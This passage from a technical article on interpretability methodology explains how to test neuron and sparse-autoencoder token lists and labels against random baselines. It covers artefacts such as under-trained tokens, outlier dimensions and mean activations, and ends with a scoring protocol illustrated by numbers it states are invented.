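If a neuron responds to pets, recall gives the overly broad label "animal" the same score as "pet", while precision gives that same score to the overly narrow "dog". The paper ran 18 measures through the test for broad labels described earlier and a second test that removes half of a correct label's matches. Only five measures reliably gave lower scores in both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation also fails when researchers calculate it on a mixture of top-activating and random examples, as OpenAI did to score its neuron labels in 2023. These tests concern labels for a neuron's inputs, but the same arithmetic applies to labels for a token list.

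### Random components at equal strength

Causal tests need two comparisons with random components or vectors that cause the same KL divergence as the component being tested. One comparison measures how the random components affect the tokens on the tested component's list. If they raise those tokens just as much, the tokens are easy to move and the tested component has no special link to them.

The other baseline measures how well each random vector's effects match its own list. Strongly amplifying any vector makes the output resemble that vector's list, so a random vector can match its list too. A researcher who reports that 14 of 30 listed tokens rose the most should also report the same count for random vectors.

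### Models that have learned nothing

The most demanding baseline replaces the whole model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper they revised in January 2026, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

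- the trained model
- the model at initialisation, before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding kept
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never has the same vector twice.

The autoencoders had 64 times as many features as the stream had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote a label for each one. To test the labels by "fuzzing", the same model received passages with certain words marked and used the label to classify whether those were the words that activated the feature. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one,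 so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The detection test, in which the judge picks out whole passages, gave similar results. Trained and random models differed more at the smallest sizes, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers. The overlap persisted when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text or changed their size.

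Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activation over distinct tokens. A feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, where typical features fired on a single token such as "small", "papers" or "Stark". Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

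Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why random models score high. Text may already consist of many sparse features packed into fewer dimensions, a structure that random layers preserve. If an input is x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros, multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which is the same sparse z in new directions. Alternatively, random layers may create sparse structure. When they passed unstructured noise through a small random network, autoencoders could describe the output with fewer active units than they needed for the input. They found some support for both reasons and leave open which matters more.

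The study by Heap and colleagues is strong evidence against using average label scores as proof of learned computation, but weaker evidence about what autoencoders find. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. It covers one family of models, and averaging the scores hides real differences between features. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that autoencoders extract much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way that words are.

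The labels described inputs, so the study didn't test token lists. A similar problem probably affects token lists in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does. If the layers are random but the embeddings are trained, the list for a feature that detects "tasks" might just be "tasks", "task" and "Tasks", much as the "primary" feature's list repeated the word it detects. The list would be coherent even though the layers had learned nothing. This baseline adds little for MLP neurons, because a neuron in a randomised layer just has a random writing vector.

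A fully randomised model is also a weak baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests closer comparisons, such as randomising only one block or using a partly trained checkpoint. If a list keeps its score when only its own layer is randomised, that layer's training can't explain the score.

### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. Their baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on label accuracy (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90), on detecting a concept such as sentiment with few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A successful edit changes the model's output for the country Paris is in to Japan, for example, but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French.

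The baselines were less random than these figures suggest. The most successful one let each feature's direction move until its cosine with the random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, the learned part of the vector is 0.6 times the vector's total length. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is about 29 times the typical size of a random vector's component along any given direction. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training.

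Even so, the fixed version matched the trained one at detecting concepts with a single feature, with an accuracy of 0.70 at one setting. Each feature in the fixed version has a random writing vector, so its token list is random too. A feature can therefore detect a concept in text while its list is meaningless, so a good activation-based score can't validate the list.

Similarly, a successful edit using a group of features doesn't confirm the token list of any one of them. An edit can combine many of the autoencoder's 73,728 directions, and combining that many random directions could also produce almost any change.

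### Tokens that rank highly for other reasons

Baselines can show that something other than the component is raising a score. Four known artefacts are often the cause, and the usual correction for each can also distort the token list.

A token with a long unembedding row gets extreme scores from many components because scores are dot products. The usual correction is to rank tokens by cosine, as *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) does before GPT-o3 sorts the top 50 into topics. But the model computes logits with dot products. In the toy example, the component raises the logit of "dog" the most, but "dog" ranks third by cosine, at 0.89, behind "puppy" at 0.99 and "cat" at 0.95. Cosine lists may be easier to read, but researchers should use dot products to predict logit changes.

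**Under-trained tokens.** Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, so some tokens, such as the username " SolidGoldMagikarp", hardly ever occur in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) explain that training pushes the unembedding rows of tokens that are never the right answer away from the model's average output, so these rows point in a similar direction. A vector that points the same way will have all of these tokens in its list. A coherence score based on the unembedding would then be high even though the tokens have no meaning in common.

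Land and Bartolo find candidates by their similarity to tokens known to be unused, or by their short input embeddings. They then test whether the model can repeat each candidate when strongly prompted to. The tokens that failed this test numbered 67 in GPT-2 XL, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B, typically between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. The usual correction is to delete these tokens before ranking. Deleting every candidate would also remove usable tokens. In OLMo, only 175 of the 993 candidates failed the repetition test, so the other 818 are presumably usable, and many are probably rare words. Deletion can also hide a real function, since the model has to keep unused tokens improbable and some component may do that.

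*SV-Detect* (2026) reads token lists from vectors that separate machine-written from human text, and treats tokens that appear at only one layer as likely artefacts. This check can't be used on a neuron, because a neuron exists in only one layer.

**Outlier dimensions.** A few coordinates of a model's final vector take extreme values on most inputs. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 of them in each of eight models. When they kept only the 36 in Pythia-12B and set the rest to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 texts. A component that writes to these coordinates may therefore have "the", "a" and "in" at the top of its token list, whatever else it does.

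One can set these outlier coordinates to zero before making the list, but some models use them. Removing them lowered Pythia-12B's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, but made almost no difference in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Removing as many random coordinates changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1%. If a component promotes common words, zeroing the outliers also removes the evidence that it does so.

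Activations in a language model tend to have a large average that is the same for every text. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) show how this average affects a token list in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. For each of three genres, they averaged GPT-2 XL's layer 29 activations over stories and projected the result onto the vocabulary, before and after subtracting the average over general training text.

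| Genre | Top five tokens before | Top five tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce |
| Science fiction | the same five | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar |
| Sports | the same five | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

The uncorrected list would score well on coherence because "enormous", "massive" and "immense" are near synonyms, but it contains no information about genre. Swapping labels between genres would reveal this.

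Subtracting the mean also improved steering. In GPT-J-6B, centred vectors made the model perform simple tasks, such as naming capitals, with 45.7% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 29.2% without centring. Centring didn't help at every layer. The result also depends on the reference text, because subtracting the average over stories would remove anything the three genres share. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses the same idea to compare two models. It subtracts one model's activations from the other's, which cancels what they share, and projects the difference.

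A neuron's writing vector is fixed, so it has no average over texts to subtract. Subtracting the average unembedding row instead changes every token's score by the same amount, so a list of tokens ranked by dot product stays the same.

### Choices made after seeing the results

If a researcher tries lists of 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 tokens and reports the best score, a meaningless vector has five chances to pass. If each list had an independent 5% chance of passing, 23% of meaningless vectors would pass at least once. The lists overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. To avoid this bias, researchers can fix the list length in advance, give the random vectors the same five chances, or use statistics of the whole score distribution, as *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* does.

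Liu and Deng set a good example for large studies. They measured spelling similarity and cosine similarity over the top ten tokens, and entropy over the top 100. For each type of list, they set the cut-offs at one layer and applied them to all the others. That layer was two-thirds of the way through each model for lists of promoted tokens and near the start for lists of input tokens. A Llama judge without access to the pass/fail results agreed closely with them (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). However, the procedure favours variants of one word, so a list like "coffee, tea, soda" could fail on spelling.

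Picking out striking components causes a similar problem. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. If all of them had random writing vectors, about 31 would still pass a test at the 1% level, and a paper could show only those. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recommends stating specific, measurable hypotheses that a test could refute. For token lists, that means drawing components at random and reporting all of them. A researcher who searches the whole layer needs a stricter threshold, such as 0.05 / 3,072. A p-value that low requires at least 61,439 random vectors for comparison, which is easy for coherence but takes a lot of compute for causal tests.

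Using the same model to write and judge labels can also bias the score. Heap and colleagues used one Llama model for both tasks, and Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both. The model may interpret a vague phrase the same way in both roles when a person wouldn't. Testing with swapped labels shows whether the judge is generally too lenient, but it doesn't detect this shared interpretation, so the judge should come from a different model family and people should check a sample.

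Averaging over layers or over kinds of token list can hide how coherence changes with depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng found that the share of features with a coherent list of promoted tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share with a coherent list of input tokens started very high and became negligible after the first third of the network. Pooling the two could make coherence look roughly constant with depth. In Gemma-2-9B, the pass rate averaged 25.6%, but it was high in the early and late layers and low in the middle.

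### Scoring one neuron

The following protocol puts these precautions together for a neuron from the middle of GPT-2 small.

1. **Fix the choices.** Draw the neuron at random. Before looking at its list, record the list length (30), the ranking rule (dot product), the tokens to exclude (only confirmed under-trained ones), the measures and the number of baselines.
2. **Make and split the list.** Give 15 tokens to the labeller and hide the other 15. Keep variants such as "coffee" and "Coffee" in the same half.
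3. **Score coherence.** Use an embedding from another model to calculate the mean cosine between the 30 tokens. Do the same for 999 random vectors with the covariance of real activations.
4. **Score the label.** Ask a judge from another model family to find the 15 hidden tokens among 45 distractors from other neurons' lists, and calculate F1. Repeat with the labels of 99 other neurons. Accepting all 60 tokens would score 0.40.
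5. **Ablate.** On texts where the neuron is active, replace its activation with its average, and separately with values from other texts. Compare the fall in the listed tokens' logits with the fall for control tokens of similar frequency. Repeat with 99 other neurons, scaled to cause the same KL divergence, on the same tokens.
6. **Amplify.** Raise the neuron to a preset KL and count how many listed tokens are among the 30 that rise most. Do the same for 99 random vectors, each with its own list.
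7. **Report everything.** Put each result beside its baseline, including the failures.

With invented numbers, the report might look like this:

| Measure | Neuron | Average baseline | Baselines at least as high | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.19 | 12 of 999 | 0.013 |
| Label F1 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0 of 99 | 0.01 |
| Extra fall in listed logits when ablated (0.60 predicted) | 0.24 | 0.01 | 2 of 99 | 0.03 |
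| Listed tokens among the 30 that rise most | 14 | 12 | 31 of 99 | 0.32 |

This neuron has a real theme and a label that fits it better than other neurons' labels do. Removing it lowers the listed tokens specifically, but by only 40% of the predicted amount, so later layers probably make up for some of the loss. The 14 matching tokens under amplification are no evidence, at this strength, that the neuron has learned to promote those tokens, because random vectors do nearly as well with their own lists. Without that baseline, the match would look like the most impressive result, since two random sets of 30 tokens would share almost none.
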